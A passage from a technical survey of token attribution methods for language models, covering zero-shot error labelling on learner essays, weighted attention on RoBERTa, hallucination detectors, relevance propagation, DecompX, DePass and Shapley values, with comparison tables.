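A filter of width Q covers Q neighbouring tokens, and the tracing assigns its full value to each of them. Suppose a filter of width two has its largest value, 2.0, at "She go", and its weight is 1.0. It adds 2.0 to the logit once, but "She" and "go" each receive 2.0. The sum of the token scores therefore includes every filter's term Q times, so recovering the logit requires dividing these terms by Q and counting the bias only once.

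Spreading credit like this also makes the labels less precise. In the example, a filter that covers both words can detect that they don't match, but it can't show which one a teacher would correct. Width-one filters avoid this problem if their input vectors contain context, as BERT's do.

### Attention weights as token labels

*Zero-shot Sequence Labeling* (Rei and Søgaard, 2018), published three years before the final version of Schmaltz's paper, showed that an attention layer could label tokens without token-level training. Its model uses a bidirectional LSTM, which processes a sentence once in each direction and builds a vector hᵢ for each word from the word and its context. A small network then turns hᵢ into a relevance score uᵢ.

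The usual next step is a softmax, which makes the weights sum to 1, as in attention-based MIL. That suits translation, where one word often corresponds to one other word. It is a bad fit for errors, because a sentence may have several or none, and a softmax has to put its full weight somewhere even in a perfect sentence. Rei and Søgaard instead passed each relevance number through a sigmoid and normalised afterwards:

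ãᵢ = σ(uᵢ), aᵢ = ãᵢ/(ã₁ + … + ã_N).

The model uses the normalised weights aᵢ to average the word vectors into a sentence vector, and further layers predict the sentence label from that vector. Each unnormalised weight ãᵢ can take any value between 0 and 1 regardless of the other words' weights, so it can be used as a token score with a cut-off of 0.5. Because aᵢ is computed by normalising ãᵢ, training the sentence classifier also trains the token scores.

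The sentence labels constrain the token scores rather loosely, though. Scores of 0.9 and 0.3 give weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and so do scores of 0.3 and 0.1. The sentence prediction is the same in both cases, but the first word is above the cut-off of 0.5 only in the first case. The sentence labels alone are not enough to determine which scores are right. Rei and Søgaard therefore added penalties on the smallest and largest scores in each sentence, partly to push the scores into a range where that cut-off makes sense.

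Attention scores cannot show evidence against a class, as was also true for slides. When Rei and Søgaard trained one model to detect positive tweets and another to detect negative ones, both gave a high weight to the word "disappointing". The word is informative for both tasks because it is strong evidence against a tweet being positive and for it being negative. Using its weight in the positive model as a token label would therefore give the wrong label. The convolutional decomposition can represent the difference because a filter value can have a negative weight.

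The paper compares attention with a gradient method on the same sentences. The gradient method sets "correct" as the target and measures how sensitive the prediction loss is to small changes in each word's vector. It then fits a normal distribution to the values for each sentence and marks words more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the loss is about equally sensitive to every word, the method marks none.

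### Finding errors in learners' essays

The standard test uses the FCE dataset of essays by learners of English, in which annotators marked the errors. It has about 28,700 sentences for training, 2,200 for development and 2,700 for testing. Every method in the table below except the last was trained only on sentence labels. Schmaltz also used sentence-level performance, not token labels, to decide when to stop training. Precision is the share of marked words that are errors, recall is the share of errors that the method marked, and F1 is their harmonic mean.

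| Method | Sentence F1 | Token precision | Token recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 58.30 | 15.30 | 50.07 | 23.44 |
| Mark everything as an error | 80.88 | 15.20 | 100.00 | 26.39 |
| Gradients, plain LSTM | 85.10 | 29.49 | 16.07 | 20.80 |
| Gradients, LSTM with attention | 85.14 | 27.62 | 17.81 | 21.65 |
| Attention weights, LSTM | 85.14 | 28.04 | 29.91 | 28.27 |
| Decomposition, widths 3 to 5, no BERT | 84.24 | 20.43 | 50.75 | 29.13 |
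| Decomposition, widths 3 to 5, BERT | 86.35 | 26.76 | 61.82 | 37.36 |
| Decomposition, width 1, BERT | 86.28 | 47.67 | 36.70 | 41.47 |
| LSTM trained on token labels | – | 49.15 | 26.96 | 34.76 |

Marking every word as an error scores higher than the coin flip, so it is the baseline to beat. Both gradient methods score below it, and LSTM attention scores less than two points above it. The baseline for the sentence column is high, because about 68% of the test sentences contain an error and a classifier that always answers "error" gets an F1 of 80.88. The trained models score only three to six points above that. Their sentence F1 scores differ by about two points, while their token F1 scores range from 20.80 to 41.47.

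The gradient methods scored lower partly because of their cut-off. Mean average precision (MAP) measures how well a method ranks the marked words above the others, without using a threshold. On this measure, Rei and Søgaard found a much smaller gap, with 46.12 and 44.52 for the gradients and 47.79 for attention. A simple count of how often words and short phrases occur in faulty sentences scored 37.75. So the gradients contained useful information about where the errors were, but the fixed rule for turning them into labels lost a good part of it.

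Without BERT, the decomposition scored 29.13, about the same as LSTM attention. Adding BERT raised the score to 37.36, and changing to width-one filters raised it to 41.47, the best result. The last gain may not be due to width alone, because the wider model had 300 filters and the width-one model had 1,000. Still, the mistakes match what one would expect if wider filters spread credit over neighbouring words. The precision and recall imply that the wider filters marked roughly 35% of all words and the width-one filters roughly 12%, when about 15% were errors.

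The decomposition over BERT also beat an LSTM trained on token labels, 41.47 to 34.76 on F1, but this mostly reflects what BERT had already learned about English. When Schmaltz trained the same layer over the same BERT on token labels, it did far better, scoring 58.70 on F0.5 compared with 44.98 for sentence labels only. F0.5 is a version of F1 that counts precision more heavily, because users of a grammar checker dislike false alarms. Training on sentence labels and using 1,000 token-labelled sentences only to move the cut-off gave 47.36. This raised precision from 47.67 to 63.89 and lowered recall from 36.70 to 23.27, so the cut-off matters a lot to a user even though F0.5 barely changes.

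These results hold for text like the training essays. When Schmaltz added 2,000 correct sentences from news articles to the test set, F0.5 fell from 44.98 to 23.76 because the model marked many correct words in the news sentences as errors. The version trained with token-level supervision also fell, from 58.70 to 40.35.

### Why attention spreads out on transformers

BERT had helped the decomposition so much that the obvious next step for attention was to replace the LSTM with a transformer like BERT. Bujel, Yannakoudakis and Rei (2021), in *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling for Transformer-based Sentence Classifiers*, did this with RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, and found that the attention layer often stopped distinguishing between words. In a sentence from a biology paper stating that a notion "may not be correct, as there seems to be further complexity", the attention layer gave 0.99 to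 every word, not only to "may" and "seems", the two that express uncertainty.

A transformer has many layers, and in each one every token's vector takes in information from the others. By the top layer, each vector can encode that some part of the sentence is uncertain. A weighted average of the vectors then classifies the sentence well whatever the weights are, so training on sentence labels doesn't teach the attention layer to give "may" more weight than "cell". Bujel and colleagues suggest that cues that span the sentence, such as "either … or", add to this effect.

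Their remedy is to raise each score to a power β before normalising:

aᵢ = ãᵢ^β/(ã₁^β + … + ã_N^β).

With β = 2, scores of 0.9 and 0.3 give weights of 0.90 and 0.10 instead of 0.75 and 0.25. If every score is 0.99, the weights stay equal for any β. The token label still comes from ãᵢ itself, so the exponent affects labels only through training, where it makes a small difference between two scores have a larger effect on the sentence vector. Bujel and colleagues tried exponents from 1 to 4 on development data and chose 2. In the biology sentence, "may" and "seems" kept scores of 0.99 and most other words fell below 0.1, although "not" wrongly got 0.94.

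They tested the change on FCE and two other datasets. BEA 2019 contains essays by learners and native speakers, also with errors marked. CoNLL 2010 marks the words that express uncertainty, which are far rarer than errors and make up less than 1% of all words. For comparison, they ran LIME, masking random words 5,000 times per sentence and fitting a simple model to the changes in the prediction. They also tried RoBERTa's own attention heads, using the one that ranked development tokens best. The figures are averages over five training runs.

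| Method | FCE F1 | FCE MAP | BEA F1 | BEA MAP | CoNLL F1 | CoNLL MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 23.19 | 33.95 | 16.73 | 27.01 | 1.63 | 14.15 |
| LSTM with soft attention | 28.73 | 48.56 | 18.53 | 31.69 | 72.42 | 87.82 |
| LIME | 24.60 | 37.90 | 2.09 | 31.41 | 57.14 | 78.44 |
| Best attention head | 24.34 | 48.04 | 19.69 | 40.55 | 25.64 | 79.82 |
| RoBERTa, soft attention | 32.16 | 48.90 | 22.92 | 35.79 | 8.45 | 20.04 |
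| RoBERTa, weighted soft attention | 33.31 | 53.91 | 24.35 | 41.07 | 67.28 | 91.18 |

The CoNLL columns show most clearly that a good sentence classifier can be very bad at labelling tokens. With plain soft attention, RoBERTa had a sentence F1 of 86.25 and a token F1 of 8.45. The exponent raised the token F1 to 67.28 and left the sentence F1 about the same, at 87.20. The old LSTM had a higher token F1, 72.42, but a lower MAP, so the sharpened model ranked the words better and had a less suitable cut-off. In their original experiments, Rei and Søgaard got 73.26 on this task, or 93% of the F1 of an LSTM trained on token labels. Detecting uncertainty is unusually easy, because a few words such as "may" mark much of it.

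Grammatical errors are harder to label, and weighted soft attention marked far too many words on both essay datasets. On FCE its precision was 20.76 and its recall 85.36, so it marked about 62% of all words. In one sentence with the misspellings "shutel" and "efect", it gave both high scores, but it also gave 0.91 to "they" and 0.83 to "of". These scores would be useful for ranking suspicious words, but a grammar checker based on them would flag too many words. On BEA, marking every word would score about 18.3, so the LSTM's labels, which scored 18.53, were effectively no better than that.

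LIME's F1 of 2.09 on BEA is well below chance because its threshold left almost every error unmarked, giving a recall of 1.13%. Its ranking was weak too, with a MAP of 31.41 against 27.01 for random scores. LIME and the attention head both had the advantage of setting their thresholds on token-labelled development data, which would not be available in a strict zero-shot setting. However, the result is weak evidence of whether LIME described the classifier correctly, because LIME estimates contributions and the test is about local labels.

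The FCE scores of 41.47 for the decomposition and 33.31 for weighted soft attention are only loosely comparable. Schmaltz used the large version of BERT, while Bujel and colleagues used the base version of RoBERTa, which is smaller. When the software split a word into fragments, Schmaltz averaged their scores and Bujel and colleagues took the highest, which tends to mark more words. The attention models also trained with the penalties on the smallest and largest scores, while the decomposition reached 41.47 without them.

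The most important difference is probably that Schmaltz froze BERT, while Bujel and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on the sentence labels. Fine-tuning can put information about the sentence label into every token's vector, whereas frozen BERT was trained only to represent words in context. Max-pooling may also help, since it keeps each filter's value from only one token. I expect freezing would improve the attention method too, but neither paper tested this.

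### Labels and formal explanations

In a preprint of the same work, Schmaltz warned that the decomposition is "not suitable for model explainability in the formal sense", because many different settings of a large network's parameters can produce the same behaviour, which makes it risky to read meaning into particular ones. Schmaltz recommends the method for tagging words and extracting features. Bujel and colleagues are similarly careful. They describe agreement with the annotators as a test of plausibility and leave the question of faithfulness open.

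This caution is warranted because the tracing is exact only down to BERT's vectors and cannot show whether BERT moved evidence from one word to another. The FCE results suggest that BERT mostly keeps evidence of an error near the error, since the labels would otherwise be worse. But those results cover only one frozen model and one task, and the RoBERTa results on CoNLL show that this pattern does not always hold.

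### Finding false statements in generated answers

Since 2025, researchers have applied the same idea to answers written by large language models, where judging whether a whole answer is right takes much less work than marking each false word. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) presents HaMI, a method that treats an answer as a bag of tokens with one label. HaMI scores each token, selects the k highest-scoring tokens in each answer, and trains the detector to score the selected tokens of false answers above those of correct ones. It also encourages neighbouring tokens to have similar scores.

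*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) applies nearly the same layer as Schmaltz to the internal vectors of three language models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each token's vector passes through 256 learned features and a ReLU, max-pooling keeps each feature's largest value across tokens, and a linear layer scores the answer. GPT-5 mini provided one training label per answer. On long answers of up to 1,024 tokens, the AUC was 0.861, 0.849 and 0.788 for the three models, compared with 0.748, 0.669 and 0.720 for the best detectors that use one fixed token position.

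They also tested computing the learned features before and after max-pooling. If max-pooling comes first, each feature mixes values from many tokens and can't be credited to a single one. Computing the features first lets every value be traced to its token, and on short answers it also raised the AUC of max-pooling by 0.7 to 5.7 points.

The final layer in Fujikawa and Sato's formula has no bias, so contributions traced back to the tokens would sum exactly to the logit. But they report only how well the detector separates false answers from correct ones, and leave locating the errors to future work. Soft attention on CoNLL classified sentences well but had a token F1 of only 8.45, so a detector's good AUC on answers doesn't show that its token map is accurate.

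Generated text poses a further difficulty because the language models in these experiments, unlike BERT, process text from left to right. A token's vector therefore depends only on that token and the ones before it. Suppose an answer contains the sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and nothing earlier mentions capitals. The vector for "Sydney" can't reflect the error, because the error hasn't occurred yet. It becomes detectable only at "Australia", so a detector may well mark that word when a human annotator would mark "Sydney".

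Another option is to produce token labels automatically and train on those. Rathi and Radford (2026) did this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* to remove medical passages, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from a language model's training text. They started from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a language model's internal vectors as a combination of features, many of which people can describe in words. They labelled a token as medical if at least two medical features were four or more standard deviations above their average. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens on which any medical feature was active, so it covers "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter".

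A small classifier trained on 8.2 million tokens labelled this way had an F1 of 0.894 on held-out web pages. The score measures agreement with the automatic labels, which Rathi and Radford call noisy, so it isn't comparable with the FCE figures. They report that token classifiers, unlike document classifiers, can learn from weak labels. This is encouraging for anyone with coarse labels, but medical vocabulary is easier to detect than a wrong verb ending. A medical document usually contains many medical words, while a faulty sentence may contain a single error.

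Human token labels can also be imprecise. *Enoki* (2026), a paper on detecting false statements at several levels of detail, points out that annotators often mark a whole phrase when only a small part of it is unsupported. If an annotator marks five words because one of them, a date, is wrong, a detector that marks only the date has perfect precision but a recall of 0.2 and an F1 of 0.33. A detector that marks the whole phrase gets a perfect score. Missing words in essays cause a related problem because there is no token to label. In one example, Rei and Søgaard's model marked "Internet" because the article before it was missing, which is about as close to the error as a token label can get.

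## Splitting the prediction of an ordinary trained network

Often nobody can rebuild or retrain the network. A hospital may have bought it already trained, or it may be a large language model that few people could afford to train again. Analysts then have to work out each part's contribution from the finished computation. Some methods pass the output backwards through the layers and divide it at each neuron. Others carry a separate record of each part forwards, or remove parts and measure how the output changes. The results can disagree even when they add up to the same output, mainly because the methods differ in how they treat parts that matter only in combination.

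### Expanding the output around a reference point

Contributions are easy to find in a linear function, where each is a weight times an input. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, extend this to other functions using a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by a linear one near a chosen point. They choose a root point x̃, an input for which the output is zero, and write

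f(x) = Σₚ [∂f/∂xₚ at x̃] · (xₚ − x̃ₚ) + ε.

The contribution of pixel p is the difference between its value in the image and its value at the root point, multiplied by the output's sensitivity to that pixel at the root point. The remainder ε is the error of the linear approximation. For a photograph of a building, a good root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred out, so that only the building's pixels differ.

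The split depends heavily on the root point. In the agreement error, x₁ and x₂ stood for "She" and "go", and the output was x₁x₂ at (1, 1). Around (0, 0), both slopes are zero, so each word gets 0 and the entire output of 1 is left in ε. Around (1, 0), the second word gets all of the output. Good root points are also hard to find in a deep network. Samek and colleagues warn that the search can end at an adversarial example, which looks the same as the original but has a very different output. The slopes are also noisy. When they ran an image classifier on a video of an athlete lifting a barbell, the slope of the "barbell" score changed much faster from frame to frame than the score did.

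Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, reduces this noise by averaging the slopes along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + t(x − x′)] dt.

Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the slope of x₁x₂ with respect to each input rises steadily from 0 to 1 and averages 1/2, which produces the equal split described earlier. This method doesn't change the network or hold anything fixed. It requires one forward and one backward pass for each step along the line.

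Montavon and colleagues' deep Taylor decomposition instead expands one neuron at a time. The output neuron starts with a relevance (their word for contribution) equal to the output. The method redistributes this relevance to the neurons that feed the output neuron, then layer by layer down to the pixels. A single neuron is simple enough for a formula to give its root point, so the method needs only one forward and one backward pass.

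Each way of choosing the root point gives a different rule. Suppose a neuron without a bias receives inputs of 3 and 1 through weights of 1 and −1. It outputs 2 and has a relevance of 2 to pass down. The table includes two rules from deep Taylor decomposition and one from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an earlier method that works backwards in the same way.

| Rule | Shares are proportional to | First input | Second input |
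|---|---|---|---|
| w² (deep Taylor) | squared weight | 1 | 1 |
| z⁺ (deep Taylor) | input × weight, positive weights only | 2 | 0 |
| ε (LRP) | input × weight | 3 | −1 |

All three splits sum to 2. The w² rule doesn't take the size of the inputs into account, and the z⁺ rule doesn't show that the second input lowered the output. Montavon and colleagues chose rules that give no negative scores, which assumes that nothing in the image contradicts the class. They admit that more than one split can meet this requirement and have the correct total.

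The method was tested on a small network that detects a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. Expanding the whole network around the nearest root point lost a large fraction of the output, while expanding it neuron by neuron preserved the output. Guaranteeing this required training the network with biases of zero or below, so that an all-zero input always gives zero. Most trained networks don't meet that condition.

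### Relevance propagation in transformers

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, describe how LRP works on current architectures. If neuron i has activation zᵢ and neuron j in the next layer has relevance Rⱼ, the ε-rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [zᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ))] · Rⱼ,

where zⱼ is the weighted sum that neuron j receives, including its bias. The small number ε prevents division by almost nothing. Suppose two inputs add 3.0 and −2.9 to a neuron whose relevance is 1. Without ε they would get 30 and −29. With ε = 0.1 they get 15 and −14.5, which is less extreme but sums to 0.5, so half the relevance has disappeared. Biases also absorb relevance, so the token scores add up to the logit only if all biases are zero.

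The ε-rule covers linear layers but not attention or normalisation, two other operations in a transformer. Attention multiplies weights by vectors, and both depend on the input. Normalisation divides each vector by a measure of its own size. LRP treats the attention weights and the divisor as constants, which makes both operations linear. As a result, a token gets no credit for directing attention to another token. Suppose an attention weight of 0.8 multiplies a value of 5, adding 4 to the next layer. LRP assigns all 4 to the token that supplied the value, even if another token raised the weight from 0.1 to 0.8.

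AttnLRP, a 2024 variant, gives 2 to the value and 2 to the weight, then passes the weight's half back to the tokens that determined it. This credits tokens that influence attention, but splitting a product evenly is only a convention. Its rule for the softmax that produces the weights also does not preserve the total exactly. A third method, ALTI-Logit, holds the weights fixed and does not trace the output of feed-forward blocks (the layers that process each token's vector separately) back to the tokens, so its token scores sum to the logit only when combined with separate scores for those blocks.

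None of these methods requires the user to choose a baseline. They divide the whole output, which amounts to using a baseline output of zero, although there may be no actual sentence that produces that output. Arras and colleagues report that LRP and AttnLRP take one forward and one backward pass, while ALTI-Logit takes two forward passes. They also found a way to compute AttnLRP with ordinary gradient software, and it ran about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the existing toolbox.

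### Carrying each token's share forward

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, work in the other direction. They write the vector at position i as a sum with one component per input token:

xᵢ = xᵢ←₁ + xᵢ←₂ + … + xᵢ←_N.

At the start, each token's vector consists entirely of its own component. Every layer then transforms the components separately, and at the top the classifier turns them into contributions to each class. With the attention weights αᵢⱼ held fixed, a single attention head turns the components of token k into

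zᵢ←ₖ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ xⱼ←ₖ W,

where W is the head's weight matrix. Normalisation divides every component by the standard deviation of the whole vector, which is also fixed.

The activation function in the feed-forward blocks is hard to split because it is non-linear. DecompX replaces it with a straight line through the origin whose slope is the neuron's actual output divided by its actual input. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 3 from "go" and −1 from "school". Its input and output are both 2, so the slope is 1 and the two contributions stay 3 and −1. If "school" contributes −4 instead, the input is −1 and the output is 0, so the slope is 0 and both contributions become 0. A split with fixed slopes cannot show that "school" blocked an output of 3.

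DecompX also divides each bias among the components, giving more to those that are large and point along the same line as the bias vector. The final contributions therefore sum to the logit, whereas LRP's token scores generally do not.

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, apply the same idea to language models that generate text. They hold each feed-forward neuron's output fixed and divide it among the components with a softmax. If component m adds aₘ to the neuron's input, its share of the neuron's output is

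exp(aₘ) / [exp(a₁) + … + exp(a_M)].

The shares sum to 1, so the total is again exact. However, exp(0) is 1, so a token that contributed 0 to a neuron's input still gets some of the neuron's output. If one of ten tokens adds 2 and the others add 0, the first gets 45% of the output and each of the others gets 6%. DecompX's straight line would give the first token all of it.

The softmax also makes the split depend on how the parts are grouped, so a word's score can differ from the sum of its fragments' scores. In "Catalonia belongs to the continent of", the fragments "Catal" and "onia" scored 6.16 and 1.27, a total of 7.43. When Hong and colleagues treated "Catalonia" as one part, it scored 6.38. The other words gained about the difference, so the total over all the words barely changed.

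One forward pass gives the contributions to every possible next word, whereas a backward method needs a new pass for each word. Memory use grows with the square of the input length, although Hong and colleagues describe the overhead as minimal. A 1,000-token prompt has a million components per layer. If each component is a vector with 4,096 entries, that is about 4 billion numbers, or 8 gigabytes at two bytes each.

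### Removing parts and running the network again

The most direct test of a part is to remove it:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x without part i).

One way to score a part of the input is to remove it and measure how much the output changes. The network computes new attention weights and activations for the changed input. The user has to choose what replaces the removed part, and this replacement is called the baseline. Samek and colleagues note that greying out part of an image can create visual artefacts, so some researchers fill the gap with a generative model. Scoring n parts takes n + 1 evaluations of the network, and the scores generally don't add up to the output.

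Shapley values, the averages over every order of adding the parts, do have the correct total. With v(S) for the output when only the parts in set S are present,

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S runs over all sets that do not contain part i. The scores sum to the output with every part present minus the output with none. An exact calculation needs 2ⁿ evaluations, which is over a million for a sentence of 20 words. Kernel SHAP, the usual approximation, evaluates a sample of these sets and fits a linear model to the results. LIME does something similar but weights the samples differently, and its scores need not have the correct total.

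Many of these inputs look unlike anything in the training data. When 15 of a sentence's 20 words are missing, the network's output may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary text. SHAP often fills the gaps with values from training examples, which avoids blanks but can produce combinations that never occur in real data.

### Why AND and OR get the same scores

Two words can make a sentence faulty together or separately. "She go to school" is an AND, because the error needs both "She" and "go", and correcting either word removes it. "She go to school with two friend" is an OR, because either of its two mistakes is enough to make the sentence faulty, and an editor has to correct both. The table represents each case as a function that outputs 1 for a faulty sentence and 0 for a correct one.

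| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither part | 0 | 0 |
| Output with one part | 0 | 1 |
| Output with both parts | 1 | 1 |
| Drop from removing either part | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each part | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Removing parts one at a time gives scores that sum to 2 for AND and 0 for OR, although the output is 1 in both cases. Shapley values have the right total, but they are 1/2 for each part in both cases, so the editor can't tell from them whether one correction is enough. Any other complete method that treats interchangeable parts alike gives the same scores, because the two parts are interchangeable in both AND and OR.

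The missing information is in the interaction,

I = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅),

which is +1 for AND and −1 for OR. It is the amount left over after each part has received what it adds alone, and it belongs to the pair. One could give 70% of it to the first part and 30% to the second, and the scores would still sum to the output. Splitting it equally is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the network makes it the correct one.

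The same choice arises in how relevance propagation handles biases. A ReLU neuron that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) is an AND. With both inputs on, the ε-rule gives 1 to each input and −1 to the bias. A network for OR can compute x₁ + x₂ − max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the rule then gives 0 to each input and 1 to the bias. These scores match the effect of removing each input, but they sum to the output only if the bias is counted, and the bias is not part of the input. Sharing the biases out among the inputs, as DecompX does, would make the input scores sum to the output, but each input would get 1/2 in both networks, so the scores would no longer distinguish AND from OR.

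Interactions matter when people use contributions to decide what to delete. In *FRUGALPROMPT*, Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues (2025) shortened prompts for language models by keeping only the highest-scoring tokens. When they used DecompX scores to remove half the tokens, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 fell from 94.9% to 86.8% on classification and from 78.6% to 26.5% on reasoning problems. They suggest that reasoning depends more on combinations of tokens. Some of the loss may also have occurred because the scores came from a small BERT model and so didn't measure contributions to Llama's output.

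Raiyan and colleagues prove a limit on the damage that deletion can do, assuming that deleting two tokens together never does much more damage than the sum of the damage from deleting each alone. They expect redundant tokens to satisfy this easily, since deleting both "may hurt less than the sum". The OR case is a counterexample, because if a prompt states a fact twice, deleting either copy alone does no damage, but deleting both loses the fact.

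### Logit shares and probability shares

Whether two parts interact also depends on the scale. The two words that each added 2 to a logit of 0 do not interact on the logit scale. On the probability scale, where they gave 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98, the interaction is 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28, which resembles OR. If the logit starts at −4 instead, the same two words raise the probability from 0.02 to 0.12 and then to 0.50, so the interaction is +0.28, which resembles AND. The words add the same amounts to the logit in both cases, but their effect on the probability also depends on the starting logit.

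Integrated gradients and Shapley values can split a probability directly, with the probability as f. Each word then contributes 0.24 to the rise from 0.50 to 0.98. DecompX and DePass split the logit instead, because their last step relies on the logit being a linear function of the final vector.

A language model's logits need care for another reason. Adding the same amount to the logit of every possible next word changes none of the probabilities, so part of a logit may have no effect on the choice of word. Hong and colleagues give DePass scores for "The capital of France is" with two possible next words:

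| Next word | The | capital | of | France | is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1.20 | 8.94 | 1.02 | 5.06 | 1.20 |
| known | 1.91 | 6.00 | 1.41 | 1.80 | 1.41 |
| Difference | −0.71 | 2.94 | −0.39 | 3.26 | −0.21 |

"Capital" has by far the largest score for "Paris", but much of that also supports "known". The difference between the two words' scores determines how much more likely "Paris" is than "known", and "France" contributes slightly more to it than "capital" does. This difference is the better quantity to split when explaining why the network favors one word over another.

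Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, proposes an exact split of the probability, but across the network's layers and not across input tokens. The method takes the vector at a chosen layer, applies the model's final normalisation and output layer to it, and reads off the probability of the target word. With p(L) for that probability at layer L, and layers L₁ to Lₖ, the contributions are

p(L₁) − p(baseline), p(L₂) − p(L₁), …, p(Lₖ) − p(Lₖ₋₁).

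The intermediate readings cancel in the sum, which leaves the final probability minus the baseline's. The baseline is an average of the vectors in the sequence. Nguyen derives the terms of the sum as integrated gradients along a path through the layers, but by the paper's proof, each term is the difference between two successive readings. The total would therefore be exact for any sequence of readings, so its exactness does not show that the readings are meaningful.

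In one example, Llama 3.2 answers that the capital of Vietnam is Hanoi, which it writes as "H" and "anoi". For "anoi", layers 12 to 15 contribute 0.03, 0.02, 0.18 and 0.19, and layer 16 contributes 0.59. For the word "capital", layer 12 contributes 0.96 and layer 14 contributes −0.08. But layer 12 is the lowest layer in the table, so its 0.96 includes the contributions of all the layers below it. The method also does not count what a layer contributes through later layers. Nguyen acknowledges this and proposes testing the scores by disabling layers, but reports no such test.

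### Tests of DePass

Hong and colleagues tested DePass on factual prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by" and on sentences in which the model must work out who receives an object. They masked the highest-scoring tokens and measured the relative drop in the probability of the correct answer. They also kept only those tokens and measured how much the probability fell. On Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, masking DePass's top tokens reduced the probability more than masking the top tokens from three gradient and three attention methods. Keeping only the top tokens gave similar results for every method, with attention doing slightly better.

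A smaller experiment shows how much the results depend on the rule for feed-forward neurons. Hong and colleagues used the factual prompts to compare their softmax rule with two linear rules on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The linear-weighted rule, which divides a neuron's output in proportion to what each component sent it, appears closest to DecompX's. A larger loss is better in the first two columns, and a smaller one is better in the last two.

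| Rule | Mask top 10% | Mask top 20% | Keep top 50% | Keep top 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.8% | 87.1% | 81.6% | 43.5% |
| Linear-norm | 64.8% | 73.6% | 87.7% | 54.9% |
| Linear-weighted | 59.4% | 66.8% | 92.3% | 71.6% |

The softmax rule did best throughout, even though it credits tokens that contributed nothing to a neuron. Hong and colleagues concede that the rule began as a heuristic. The result helps in choosing a rule for this model and task, but it gives no reason to think the softmax shares are the true ones.

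In another experiment, Hong and colleagues gave models a false statement before a question and tried to find the misleading tokens. They first trained a linear classifier on the model's internal vectors to distinguish truthful from untruthful prompts. An older method, TACS, masks the tokens whose own vectors the classifier labels untruthful. DePass traces the untruthful signal back to the input tokens that produced it and masks as many of them as TACS does. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of questions.

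| Model | CounterFact: no masking | TACS | DePass | TruthfulQA: no masking | TACS | DePass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.2 | 25.7 | 43.1 | 33.1 | 43.6 | 46.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.9 | 13.1 | 34.9 | 38.9 | 49.3 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3 | 16.0 | 59.2 | 70.3 | 71.5 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.5 | 33.3 | 55.6 | 65.6 | 74.5 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 3.5 | 17.8 | 43.3 | 46.1 | 60.1 | 51.9 |
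| Qwen2 7B | 6.5 | 23.9 | 29.7 | 47.3 | 68.4 | 64.9 |

On CounterFact, DePass did better than TACS for all six models, and it brought Llama 3.1 8B almost back to the 60.6% it scored without the false statement. This supports the idea that a token's vector can look untruthful because of something earlier in the sentence. The advantage was much smaller on TruthfulQA. TACS did better there for both Qwen2 models, contrary to the paper's claim of stronger gains overall.

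### Comparing methods on subject-verb agreement

Arras and colleagues compared backward and related methods on about 29,000 natural sentences in which the model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb. They divided the difference between the two verbs' logits among the tokens and checked whether the verb's subject got the highest score. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average over sentences of a value that is 1 when the subject ranks first, 1/2 when it ranks second, and so on. "Gradient" is the size of the output's slope for each token, and "Gradient × input" multiplies that slope by the token's vector.

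| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| LRP | 0.637 | 0.521 | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.580 | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
| Gradient | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 |
| Gradient × input | 0.316 | 0.249 | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
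| Random scores | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |

No method did best on every model. ALTI-Logit did best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP on Llama, while the plain gradient narrowly beat both LRP variants on BERT base. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the order changed between such similar architectures. Since a ranking from one model may not hold for another, it makes sense to test methods on the model in question.

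A method can rank the subject's tokens highly and still give much of the credit to other tokens. The best methods gave the subject only about 40% of all positive relevance on GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B. Zero is also a poor cut-off for turning these contributions into local labels. Labelling tokens with positive scores as part of the subject, and all others as outside it, did worse than chance for LRP, AttnLRP and ALTI-Logit.

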